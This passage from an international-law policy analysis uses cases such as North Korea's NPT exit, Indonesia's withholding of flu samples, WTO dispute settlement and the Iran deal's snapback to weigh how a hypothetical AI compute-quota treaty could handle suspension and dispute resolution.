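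A court reviewing whether North Korea had withdrawn in good faith would have had plenty to examine, starting with the one-day notice. No court had jurisdiction, so the task fell to the Security Council. The IAEA referred the matter in February 2003, but the Council took no action. At the next meeting of NPT parties, the chair kept North Korea's nameplate so that the parties would not have to decide whether it was still a member. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

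The case is weak evidence about self-judged suspension, because a government this determined to build a bomb might have ignored any procedure. But it shows a gap in the NPT. The treaty allows a state with a real complaint about deliveries to leave, but not to pause part of its restraint while remaining a member.

### Indonesia withholds its virus samples

Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) went better for the weaker state. For more than 50 years, countries had sent influenza samples to a WHO laboratory network, which used them to track the virus and prepare vaccine strains. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Vaccine makers got the samples free, but Indonesia expected that it would be unable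 to afford the vaccines or that richer countries would already have bought the supply.

Indonesia stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that the country had sovereign rights over its viruses. Indonesia also accused the WHO of breaking its own 2005 guidance, under which laboratories were to seek the country's permission before passing samples on. The United States replied that withholding samples endangered everyone and violated the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on outbreaks. Those regulations require states to report outbreaks, but states dispute whether they also require handing over samples. No court or committee ruled on either complaint.

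The refusal led the World Health Assembly, which includes all WHO members, to open negotiations in May 2007. Indonesia sent only a few samples while they continued. In 2011 the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Laboratories in the network now share samples under standard terms, and companies that receive them must choose from a list of commitments, such as giving the WHO at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as it is produced. Companies that use the network also jointly pay half of its annual running costs.

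Indonesia deserves only part of the credit for the Framework. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine, which made Indonesia's complaint look like a correct prediction. The Framework is also not a treaty, although its contracts with companies are binding. Still, without Indonesia's refusal to share samples, there would probably have been no negotiations in 2007. If Indonesia had needed the other members' permission to withhold samples, it would have needed the votes of the countries it was complaining about.

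Indonesia's refusal was safer than one in an AI treaty would be, because Indonesia held something that others urgently needed and could resume sending samples at any time. It did risk other people's health, since a dangerous mutation might have gone unnoticed, but this did not happen. In the invented treaty, the closest match to virus samples would be the reports and test results that the leading states need to know what the restrained states are building.

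### The arguments for and against

A self-judging clause appeals to the 40 restrained states mainly because nobody can veto their response. Industrial countries can block a decision under the Montreal Protocol, but the five leading states could not block a suspension under a self-judging clause. They would reply that they could not block a dishonest suspension either, and would demand the same clause for themselves. The quota would then last only as long as each leading state considered it safe.

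International judges faced this problem in the 1950s, when France sued Norway over unpaid loans. France had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction but kept the right to decide which disputes were domestic and therefore outside it. Judge Hersch Lauterpacht thought that a state which alone decides how far it is bound "has undertaken no obligation". States could invoke each other's reservations, so Norway relied on the French one, and the case failed. A party that writes a broad self-judging clause into a treaty should assume that the other side will use it too.

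Supporters also argue that if a restrained state can suspend within days, its credible threat to do so gives a leading state a reason to deliver on time. Indonesia's case supports this argument, and Iran's reductions in compliance after 2019 support it more ambiguously. The objection is that a threat is only as strong as what the state can withhold, so it is strongest for states that already have the chips, whose suspension would also be the most dangerous.

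Critics worry most that states will use self-judging clauses as a pretext, and the analysis of Russia's transit restrictions gives them some evidence. But these clauses have not always led to abuse. A 1958 convention on arbitration lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign award if they find it contrary to their country's public policy. Schill and Briese report that such refusals have been rare and that courts in most countries read the exception narrowly. In the NPT's more than 50 years, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. These records offer only limited reassurance, because courts gain little from refusing to enforce an award and most NPT parties never wanted a bomb, whereas many governments may want a powerful AI model.

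The other objection is that states with an equal right to judge are not equally able to bear the consequences of using it. If one of the 40 suspends its reports, the five can cut off the rest of its quota and also restrict its trade or withdraw aid. North Korea withstood years of sanctions, partly because China kept trading with it and partly because its government could impose the hardship on its people. A democracy that depends on one leading state for its defence and cloud services may never use its formal right.

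A vote does not remove this inequality, as defenders of self-judging clauses can point out, because a government that fears retaliation may also be afraid to vote against a leading state. But 40 governments voting together are harder to punish than one acting alone. A self-judging clause gives each government the right to suspend first, and most would probably prefer to wait for another to do it.

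## How do collective decisions get blocked, and can the rules prevent it?

States that want to respond to a breach together need a body that can reach a decision, and existing treaties offer three main models. The UN Security Council can act only if none of its five permanent members votes against the proposal. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can find a state in breach by majority vote. At the World Trade Organization, expert panels judge disputes, and members must accept a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. The majority vote has proved the hardest to block, but it applies only to the obligations of states without nuclear weapons, not to the nuclear powers' commitment to pursue disarmament.

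### Five states with a veto

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, has no inspectors of its own. A party that suspects a breach can call a meeting of the parties under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Russia tried both in 2022, after accusing Ukraine and the United States of forbidden weapons work. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts that the parties met in September but reached no consensus on whether the accusations had merit. Russia then asked the Council to set up a commission of all its members to investigate. According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), this would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered into an alleged breach of the Convention.

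On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint*. Any one of the three votes against would have defeated it, and it was also seven votes short of the nine it needed. One abstaining delegation said the allegations lacked evidence, so the veto probably did not stop a sound complaint. But the United States was voting on an inquiry into its own conduct, and could have vetoed it even if the evidence had been strong.

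If the hypothetical AI treaty sent complaints to the Security Council, the 40 restrained states would face the same obstacle. The leading states would surely include the United States and China, and either could veto even a request to count the computing hours delivered, before anyone discussed whether suspension was justified.

### A board that decides by majority

A majority rule removes the veto, but it doesn't make the voters independent. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member governments, none with a veto, and usually acts by consensus. On 24 September 2005 it voted to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists 22 votes in favour, one against (Venezuela) and 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. Nuclear Engineering International reported that India's vote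 in favour surprised observers, who saw it as a sign of India's new relationship with the United States.

The board next found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The 19 votes came from just over half of the board's members. In response, Iran immediately announced a new enrichment facility "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025).

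The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that, after this finding, the board needed a separate resolution to report Iran to the Council. The board passed it in September 2026, about 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia could not stop the board, but either can veto Council action on the report. UN sanctions on Iran had already returned in 2025 through a separate mechanism tied to the Iran nuclear deal.

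One member did not vote in September 2026 because it was behind on its payments, according to diplomats cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The invented treaty could similarly suspend a leading state's vote on quota complaints while its deliveries are late. But a leading state that withholds computing time for security reasons will say it owes nothing, so somebody would have to decide whether it does owe computing time before suspending its vote.

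The board can find that a state without nuclear weapons has broken its safeguards duties. No comparable body votes on whether the nuclear powers have kept their promises, made in the same treaty, to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. Copying this arrangement would leave the 40 with no body to hear complaints about their quota. One defence of the imbalance is that inspectors can measure uranium, but nobody can measure whether a government is sincerely pursuing disarmament. That defence would be weaker for a quota stated in hours of computing, which can be measured.

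### How trade law took away the loser's veto

Before 1995, expert panels heard disputes under the GATT, but their reports became binding only if the members adopted them by consensus, so the losing state could block a report by objecting. In June 1992 five Latin American countries complained about European restrictions on banana imports, and GATT members never adopted the panel's report (Simi and Kaushik 2008). The report would have changed little, because the Europeans had already decided to replace those restrictions with a common import regime. That regime led to a much longer dispute under the WTO.

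When the WTO began work in 1995, its members kept consensus but began requiring it to block decisions in disputes rather than to make them. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any member present. Under reverse consensus, the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, must adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or they all agree to reject it, so the winning state can prevent rejection by objecting. Reverse consensus also applies to setting up a panel, adopting an appeal ruling and authorising a winner to suspend its obligations. In Hovi and Sprinz's terms, the members kept the voting rule but changed the reversion rule, which determines what happens when they don't agree.

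A state can also stall at smaller steps, and the rules provide a fallback for many of them. If the accused state doesn't answer a request for talks within ten days, the complainant can ask for a panel. If the two sides can't agree on the panel's members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. If they can't agree on how long the losing state has to comply, an arbitrator sets the period, which should not normally exceed 15 months.

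In exchange, members accepted Article 23 of the dispute rules, which forbids them to decide on their own that another member has broken a WTO agreement, or to suspend obligations in response without authorisation. A member with a trade complaint must wait for a ruling, which the United States did not have to do in the Air Services dispute.

In the WTO banana dispute, the United States acted against European imports before it had authorisation. In January 1999, it asked to suspend trade concessions worth $520 million, and the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, demanded arbitration over the amount. On 3 March, before the arbitrators had reported, the United States stopped settling the final customs bill on European products worth over $500 million. The Communities requested consultations the next day (WTO, 2011), and the United States argued, as part of its defence, that the Europeans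 had used delaying tactics. The WTO authorised a suspension on 19 April.

The trade procedure is slow even when nobody stalls. The usual limits allow two months for talks, 12 months from setting up a panel to adopting an appealed report, up to 15 months to comply, and two months for arbitration. The total of 31 months is about as long as notice and conciliation take under the Vienna Convention, but only the trade procedure ends in a binding decision.

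### How large may the response be?

A member that wins a WTO dispute need not prove that the breach was serious. The breach is presumed harmful unless the other side shows otherwise, and its gravity affects only the size of the response, which must be equivalent to the harm. This avoids the argument the 40 would face under Article 60 over whether a breach was material.

If the loser thinks the proposed response is too large, arbitrators, normally the members of the original panel, decide whether it is. They have 60 days, during which the winner may not suspend anything, and their decision is final. The winner should first suspend obligations in the same sector of trade. If that is not practicable or effective, it may turn to another sector. In serious cases it may turn to another agreement, which trade lawyers call cross-retaliation.

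Arbitrators greatly reduced the claims in three disputes.

| Complaint | Amount requested | Amount allowed | Share allowed | What the winner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against the European Communities (bananas) | $520 million | $191.4 million | 37% | Raised duties, then agreed in 2001 to lift them |
| Ecuador against the European Communities (bananas) | $450 million | $201.6 million a year | 45% | Agreed in 2001 to give up the right |
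| Antigua and Barbuda against the United States (gambling) | $3.443 billion | $21 million a year | 0.6% | Had not used the right by April 2014 |

Arbitration prevents an excessive response without giving the losing party a veto, but it depends on a common unit. Trade disputes have one because lost sales and suspended concessions can both be valued in dollars. No one has a unit for comparing missing computing hours with refused inspections, or half a quota with a training run above the limit. The invented treaty would need to list the steps a restrained state could take for each size of shortfall, or its arbitrators would have to make up the scale.

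### What Ecuador did with its right

In February 1996 Ecuador, the United States, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico complained about the European Communities' banana rules, which gave preference to growers in African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. They won in 1997. In April 1999 another panel found that the revised rules still broke WTO law. That November Ecuador asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million.

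Ecuador told the arbitrators that raising tariffs on European goods was not practicable or effective at the time. It wanted to suspend obligations on wholesale services and intellectual property instead, according to the WTO's *Dispute Settlement Reports 2000* (2002). The European Communities objected to the amount and to the move from one agreement to another. The arbitrators allowed Ecuador to withdraw protection from European copyright, place names and industrial designs, but only for the part of the $201.6 million it could not reach through goods and services. They barred it from targeting investment goods and industrial raw materials, presumably because taxing these would mainly have hurt Ecuador.

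The authorisation came in May 2000, more than four years after the complaint. USTR's *Regime for the Importation, Sale and Distribution of Bananas*, a history of the case, does not mention any use of it. Under the settlements of April 2001, the United States agreed to lift duties it was already charging, while Ecuador agreed only to give up a right. Ecuador therefore probably never used the authorisation.

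It is hard to know how much the right to suspend helped Ecuador. Both settlements promised the same new import rules, and the Communities had been facing American duties for two years. They also needed the WTO's members to waive the ordinary rules for their banana preferences, and Ecuador promised to lift its objection to one waiver and support another. Ecuador's ability to obstruct these waivers may have mattered as much as its right to suspend.

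Despite the settlement, Ecuador complained in November 2006 that the newest European rules were also unlawful. The Communities replied that the 2001 deal prevented Ecuador from complaining. The panel and the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, rejected this argument and ruled for Ecuador in 2008, almost 13 years after the first complaint. Restrained states that give up a right to suspend in exchange for promised deliveries should include a term that restores the right if the promise is not kept. The United States had such a term in its own settlement, which let it reimpose duties if the promised rules did not take effect by January 2002.

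### What Antigua did with its right

In March 2003 Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO that American laws shut out its online gambling companies. It won in 2005, and in March 2007 a panel found that the United States had still not complied. Antigua asked for $3.443 billion, a figure that ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* traces to a consultant's estimate of lost gambling revenue. In December 2007 the arbitrator allowed $21 million a year and let Antigua collect it by suspending American intellectual property rights. Tariffs would have raised prices in Antigua and hurt few American exporters.

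Meanwhile the United States began changing its trade commitments. The USTR responded to the award by saying that once the changes were complete, the dispute would be "moot" and there would be no basis for any suspension. The same tactic would appeal to a leading state that had lost a case over its quota. Unless the treaty bars a state from revising its own promise while a complaint is pending, or requires full compensation for the revision, the state can remove the duty instead of performing it.

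Antigua obtained formal authorisation only in January 2013, five years after the award, and had not used it by April 2014 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014). By September 2017, Antigua calculated that the United States owed it about $200 million, while the United States had offered about $2 million (New, 2017, *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO*). Antigua has since said that a settlement may take another generation (Radio Jamaica News, *WTO dispute with US may take another generation to settle*).

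Nobody blocked Antigua's right to suspend, but Antigua still could not make the United States comply. It had a finding in its favour and authorisation to suspend $21 million a year in copyright and patent protection. The 40 restrained states would have a stronger threat, because the leading states care more about keeping the 40 restrained than the United States cares about losing that sum. But the safe responses open to the 40, such as withholding reports, might have little more effect than Antigua's threat did.

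### An appeal that nobody can hear

The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them, and here the ordinary consensus rule applies, so one government can block every appointment. The dispute rules require governments to fill vacancies "as they arise" but have no fallback if they do not. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, a 2026 guest post. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case.

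Losing states regained their veto when the court of appeal stopped functioning. Once a party appeals, the members may not consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete, which can't happen while the court is unable to sit. Reverse consensus remains in force, but the report never reaches the vote that would make it binding. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void", and the United States did it with the steel tariff rulings.

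IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* found that losing governments had generally appealed rather than let the reports stand. According to the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*, the WTO counted 32 rulings appealed into the void by April 2025, including 11 cases against the United States and two that it brought. But *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024), a review of disputes from 2020 to 2022, also lists appeals to arbitration and cases in which the parties did without an appeal.

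Article 23 still prohibits the winner from acting on its own. A state with a favourable panel report is therefore in some ways worse off than a state with no court to go to, which could at least take countermeasures at its own risk. The winner might argue that members gave up self-help in return for a system that works. The loser would reply that Article 23 has no exception for cases where an appeal cannot be heard. If an AI treaty forbade self-judged suspension and then lost its court, the 40 would be in the same position, unless the ban lapsed whenever the court could not sit.

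In March 2020 the EU and 15 other members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. It uses Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets two members agree to settle a dispute by arbitration. The award binds them without a vote to adopt it, and the usual rules on compliance and suspension then apply. Its first case was a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*.

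The arrangement helps only when both sides of a dispute have joined, and the United States and India have not. The United States argues that the arrangement repeats the Appellate Body's "judicial overreach", in which judges go beyond what governments agreed to. India objects that an agreement among only the willing members undermines the WTO's practice of consensus. A leading state that expects to lose cases has little reason to join an optional court.

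In 2026, a proposal to fill the vacancies, made by Colombia on behalf of 130 members, failed for the 96th time, according to Third World Network. The chair of the Dispute Settlement Body has opened talks on wider reform, but the United States doubts that even a reformed system would be viable and has hinted that it would rather settle disputes bilaterally.

The American complaint deserves some weight. The dispute rules forbid rulings that add to members' obligations, but under reverse consensus members can't realistically reject such a ruling, because the winner would have to agree. A procedure that no party can stop therefore also lets mistaken rulings through. Blocking appointments was one of the few ways a government could still resist judges it thought were mistaken.

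### Where a veto can hide

If the invented treaty adopted reverse consensus for findings of non-performance, the five leading states could still look for other ways to block a finding. The table lists five places they might look and how WTO rules deal with each.

| Stage | How a leading state could block a finding | What the WTO rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Refuse to agree on who will judge | The Director-General can choose panel members, but nobody can fill a vacant appeal seat without consensus |
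| Evidence | Withhold the usage logs | Members "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's requests |
| Adoption | Object to the report | Reverse consensus |
| Appeal | Appeal to a body that cannot sit | Nothing |
| Funding | Hold up the budget that pays the judges | Panel and appeal costs come from the common budget |

The appointment rules are the best evidence that drafting matters, because the same treaty handles the same problem in two ways. The United States could leave the Appellate Body empty, but it could not stop panels from being formed, and panels ruled against its steel tariffs three years after the Appellate Body closed. The invented treaty could let a named official fill any seat, including appeal seats, that stays empty for more than a month. The five might then try to block the official's appointment instead. Naming several appointing officials in order would make this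 harder.

An appeal needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the judges miss it. WTO rules limit appeals to 90 days but set no consequence for missing the limit. If the panel's report took effect on the 91st day, the loser could gain only three months by appealing to a court with no judges. However, a mistaken report would also take effect if the judges were just slow. The treaty could limit the harm by allowing only reversible steps, such as withholding reports, until an appeal court had ruled.

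Withholding funding is a less obvious way to block a decision because it requires no vote on the dispute. The leading states would probably pay most of a court's costs, and one of them could delay its contribution for reasons that seemed unrelated to the case. The IAEA withholds votes from members in arrears, which punishes late payment but does not replace the money. A reserve that covered several years of hearings, paid in before the first complaint, would let the judges keep working while a contribution was late.

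Withheld evidence could do the most damage to the 40, because the five hold the records of what they delivered. A panel that cannot see those records may have to reject a true complaint for lack of proof. If the treaty required the supplier to prove delivery, missing records would count against the supplier. That rule suits a dispute over the number of hours, since a leading state can release delivery records without revealing much else. It works less well when a state bases a security defence on secret intelligence.

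## What did the Iran nuclear deal show when the sanctions relief stopped?

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union lifting sanctions. Three years later the United States reimposed its sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the limits, and Iran then judged for itself that it could stop performing. The 40 restrained states would be in much the same position as Iran if half their quota failed to arrive. The JCPOA is a better test than the North Korean bargain of 1994 because it had a written clause on the right to stop performing, and inspectors measured most of what Iran did.

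The Iran deal only partly matches the AI case. It restrained a single state, which other governments suspected of having wanted a bomb. Iran's partners owed it relief from sanctions, whereas the five owe the 40 a new supply of something. The deal was also not a treaty. Its text describes both sides' commitments as "voluntary measures", so the Vienna Convention's rules on breach did not directly apply. The binding part was a separate Security Council resolution. The participants also wrote that nobody should treat the deal as a precedent for other states or for international law, which limits its use in court more than its use to drafters.

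### What each side owed

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015) includes the full text of the deal as an annex. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, which is enough for power-plant fuel, while a bomb needs about 90%. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of this uranium, weighed as hexafluoride gas, and would not enrich any at Fordow, one of its two enrichment plants. For ten years it would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, at the other plant, Natanz. IAEA inspectors would check all this.

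In return, the UN and the EU would end their nuclear sanctions, and the United States would stop applying its own to Iran's oil, banking, shipping and other sectors. Under paragraph 26, the United States would not reintroduce its sanctions. The relief began in January 2016, after the inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps.

### Thirty-five days to a self-judged suspension

Paragraph 36 allowed Iran to complain about any or all of the other participants, and allowed each of them to complain about Iran. A complaint could pass through four stages:

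1. The Joint Commission, made up of Iran and all the other participants, had 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. Any participant could then refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Alongside the ministers or instead of them, either side could ask for an advisory board of three, with one member from each side and an independent third. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion.
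3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
4. If the complaining participant was still not satisfied, and "deems the issue to constitute significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part".

The first three stages take at most 35 days, unless everyone agrees to extend the time for the Commission or the ministers. A dispute under the Vienna Convention or in the WTO can take about 31 months. The accused participant could refuse every compromise but could not stop the complainant from reaching the last stage. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The dispute resolution mechanism that could lead to the snap back* (2020) gives the same interpretation of the clause.

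This is a self-judging clause with a short waiting period. The complainant decides whether the others failed and how serious the failure is, but must first hear them out and may have to read an independent opinion. Unlike the 40, who would be acting under Article 60, Iran did not need to prove a material breach, and it could stop performing towards everyone when only one participant had failed. The clause sets no limit on the size of the response.

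Iran also claimed a shorter route. Paragraph 26 records its statement that it would treat the return of American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part. The paragraph mentions no commission, board or waiting period. The text does not indicate whether the other participants accepted this as a right or only recorded Iran's position, and Iran's critics later said Iran had to go through paragraph 36 first.

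### How the veto changed sides

A complainant that reached the last stage could also notify the Security Council. The procedure that followed, which the American representative called a "snap-back" system when the Council adopted the resolution (UN Press), starts a 30-day clock:

- A participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes" is significant non-performance.
- Council members have ten days to propose a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does, the Council's president must propose one.
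- The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
- If no such resolution passes, the six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day.

Normally, any permanent member can veto new sanctions. Under the Iran deal, the Council voted instead on whether to continue sanctions relief, so any permanent member could veto the relief. Britain, France or the United States could therefore bring back all the UN sanctions alone by giving notice and voting no, and Russia and China could not block this. Reverse consensus in trade law works the same way.

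The procedure protected only one side. Iran was a participant state, so it could have notified the Council that the United States had stopped delivering relief. But the Council would then have voted on whether to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, and an American veto would have restored them. Neither document included a step that could restore American relief or penalise the United States for ending it. Iran's only remedy was to give up its own restraint, which would give the others grounds to use snapback.

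If the hypothetical treaty copied this arrangement, one leading state could reimpose export controls on a restrained state by sending a letter, but the restrained state could not regain any computing time that way.

All the resolution's provisions would also end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old sanctions had already returned. Sanctions would come back if the Council did nothing for 30 days after a complaint, but the power to bring them back would end if nobody complained in time.

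### The United States leaves

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. He called it defective, partly because its limits would expire and it did not cover missiles. His decision did not depend on Iran having broken the deal, and the inspectors' reports did not show that it had. According to a UN report reproduced by Iran Watch, the IAEA found in February and again in May 2018 that Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed at Natanz and had not enriched above 3.67%.

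Washington never took a complaint to the Joint Commission. It reimposed its sanctions in two rounds, in August and November 2018. Iran had described exactly this event in paragraph 26.

The Joint Commission came close to a collective finding in Iran's favour. Its ministers met in Vienna on 6 July 2018, without the United States, and said they regretted the American withdrawal. The EU forbade European companies to comply with some of the reimposed American sanctions, and in January 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle trade with Iran without dollar payments. Large companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the American market. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to a few hundred thousand by the middle of 2019.

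For a year, nearly every participant agreed that Iran was performing and that the United States was not. Their agreement restored very little sanctions relief, because the United States could frighten off other countries' banks and oil buyers without anyone's consent. A leading state that controlled most of the world's AI chips would have similar power over the 40, even if the other four leading states voted against it.

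### Iran cuts back in steps

On 8 May 2019, exactly a year after Trump's announcement, Iran declared that it would stop observing some limits, citing paragraphs 26 and 36. It gave the remaining participants 60 days to rescue its oil sales and banking, and threatened further steps if they did not.

| Date | What Iran did | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Let its stock pass 300 kg and enriched to about 4.5% | 300 kg and 3.67% |
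| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Small-scale testing of listed types |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | None there for 15 years |
| January 2020 | Dropped the limit on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 3.67% |
| February 2021 | Stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments, including extra inspections | Inspections beyond its ordinary safeguards duties |
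| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 3.67% |

The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) summarises inspectors' later reports that Iran had exceeded the stock limit by nearly 50 times. It gives the limit as 202.8 kilograms, the amount of uranium in 300 kilograms of hexafluoride. The stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, which NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) describes as a short technical step from weapons grade.

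### Two complaints in 2020

On 14 January 2020 Britain, France and Germany referred Iran to the Joint Commission under paragraph 36. Their foreign ministers said that Iran had no legal grounds to cut back on its commitments because it had never triggered the dispute procedure itself. Iran replied that it had done so in May 2018, when it asked the Commission to take up the American exit. Iran has a fair point, because the clause requires a participant only to "refer the issue" and prescribes no form for doing so. But Iran never asked for an advisory board, which would have been the best way to show that it had used the procedure in full.

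Iran threatened to leave the NPT if the Europeans took the matter to the Security Council, and the Europeans did not escalate. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended the first stage on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The procedure should have taken 35 days, but it stopped in that first stage and the complaint stayed open for more than five years. This avoided a crisis at the time but left Iran exceeding its limits with no finding on the complaint.

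The United States then tried to use snapback. In August 2020, a week after the Council refused to extend an arms embargo on Iran, the United States notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Because it had left the deal two years earlier, the United States had to explain why it still counted as a participant. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution names "the United States" as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to use snapback. It also argued that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change a binding resolution.

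Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected this because a state that had announced the end of its participation was, they said, no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to act, so nobody put a resolution to a vote. When the 30 days ran out in September, the United States declared the sanctions were back, but the UN Secretary-General said he could not proceed while the matter was in doubt. The UN did not restore its committee or its list of sanctioned people and companies. In February 2021 the Biden administration withdrew the notification.

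The American reading had some support in the text, since the resolution names the United States as a participant and has no rule for a participant that leaves. But snapback works only if other states accept the letter that triggers it as valid, and in 2020 almost none did.

### The European notice and the votes of September 2025

Negotiations to revive the deal failed in 2022. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the inspectors left. The Europeans' power to restore the sanctions would expire on 18 October. They offered to postpone that date if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not agree.

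On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was in "significant non-performance". South Korea, which held the presidency in September, put forward the required resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same vote. The 30 days ended on 27 September and the sanctions returned that night.

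Each resolution received only four of the nine votes it needed, so neither failed because of a veto. The outcome still depended on the rule that sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue relief. Under ordinary rules, the nine states that voted against relief would have had to propose new sanctions, and Russia and China would have vetoed them.

### Did the sanctions validly return?

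Iran, Russia and China hold that the notice had no effect. They make three arguments, of unequal strength.

According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Russia argued that snapback could begin only after the deal's own dispute procedure, which starts with a referral to the Joint Commission. It added that the Commission had never decided to start that procedure and that the participants had reached no consensus on the European attempt. The Europeans replied that they had started it in January 2020, and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day. Paragraph 36 of the deal supports them, because it lets any participant refer a complaint without the others' agreement. But under paragraph 37 the complainant is supposed to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, and this complaint had never got past the first stage. The better reading of the binding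 resolution still favors the Europeans, because it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and its 30-day clock requires no more than a notice from a participant state that believes there is a problem.

Iran and Russia also argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and so could not invoke Iran's failures. This objection has some force. Iran never got the trade that the deal had promised, and in October 2023 the Europeans, citing Iran's violations, kept missile-related sanctions that they were due to lift. Neither the resolution nor the deal requires a complainant to have kept its own commitments. General law is stricter, and in the Danube dams case Hungary's own breaches counted against it. If the argument succeeded, it would also apply to Iran, which had been enriching uranium to 60% for more than four years.

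Their third argument is that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that it "has ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue" (Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*). But under paragraph 9, the resolution does not expire if the old sanctions have returned through snapback, so the argument depends on whether the notice of August 2025 was valid. The Europeans accept that only the paragraphs that suspended the sanctions have expired, as Security Council Report (2025) explains. No court has ruled on the dispute.

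The United States, whose own notice had failed in 2020, supported the European one. Britain's representative said that the three European countries had acted "in full accordance" with the resolution because of Iran's significant non-performance, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*.

### Sanctions without a committee

This time the UN Secretariat acted on the notice, telling member states on 28 September 2025 that the old resolutions applied again. Iran protested the same day. Unlike in 2020, the states that gave notice were undoubtedly still in the deal, and the Council had voted.

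Snapback needed no positive decision by the Council, but the Council could not run the sanctions without agreeing on a chair for the sanctions committee and on the members and mandate of an expert panel. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the Council had still not agreed on the chairs of its committees in September 2026, which left the Iran committee unable to work. Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel. On 17 September they vetoed an American draft that would have renewed the panel's mandate for a year. The draft received 11 votes in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

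Britain said after the veto that the sanctions remained "fully in force" for every UN member. The United States plans to form its own panel and invite other countries to join it (JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). France has raised the possibility of a monitoring team with Germany, Britain and the United States, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea. Such a team could collect evidence, but Iran, Russia and China would call it partisan, with some reason, since at least three of its four members would be Iran's accusers.

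Russia and China have had less success at keeping Iran off the Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. The Council adopted the agenda for its meeting of 27 October 2026 by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions (Anews, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). At the meeting, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran had still not let inspectors verify its enriched uranium. Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador called the meeting a double standard that shielded the aggressor, meaning the United States and Israel, which had gone to war with Iran again in February (AFP, in NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*).

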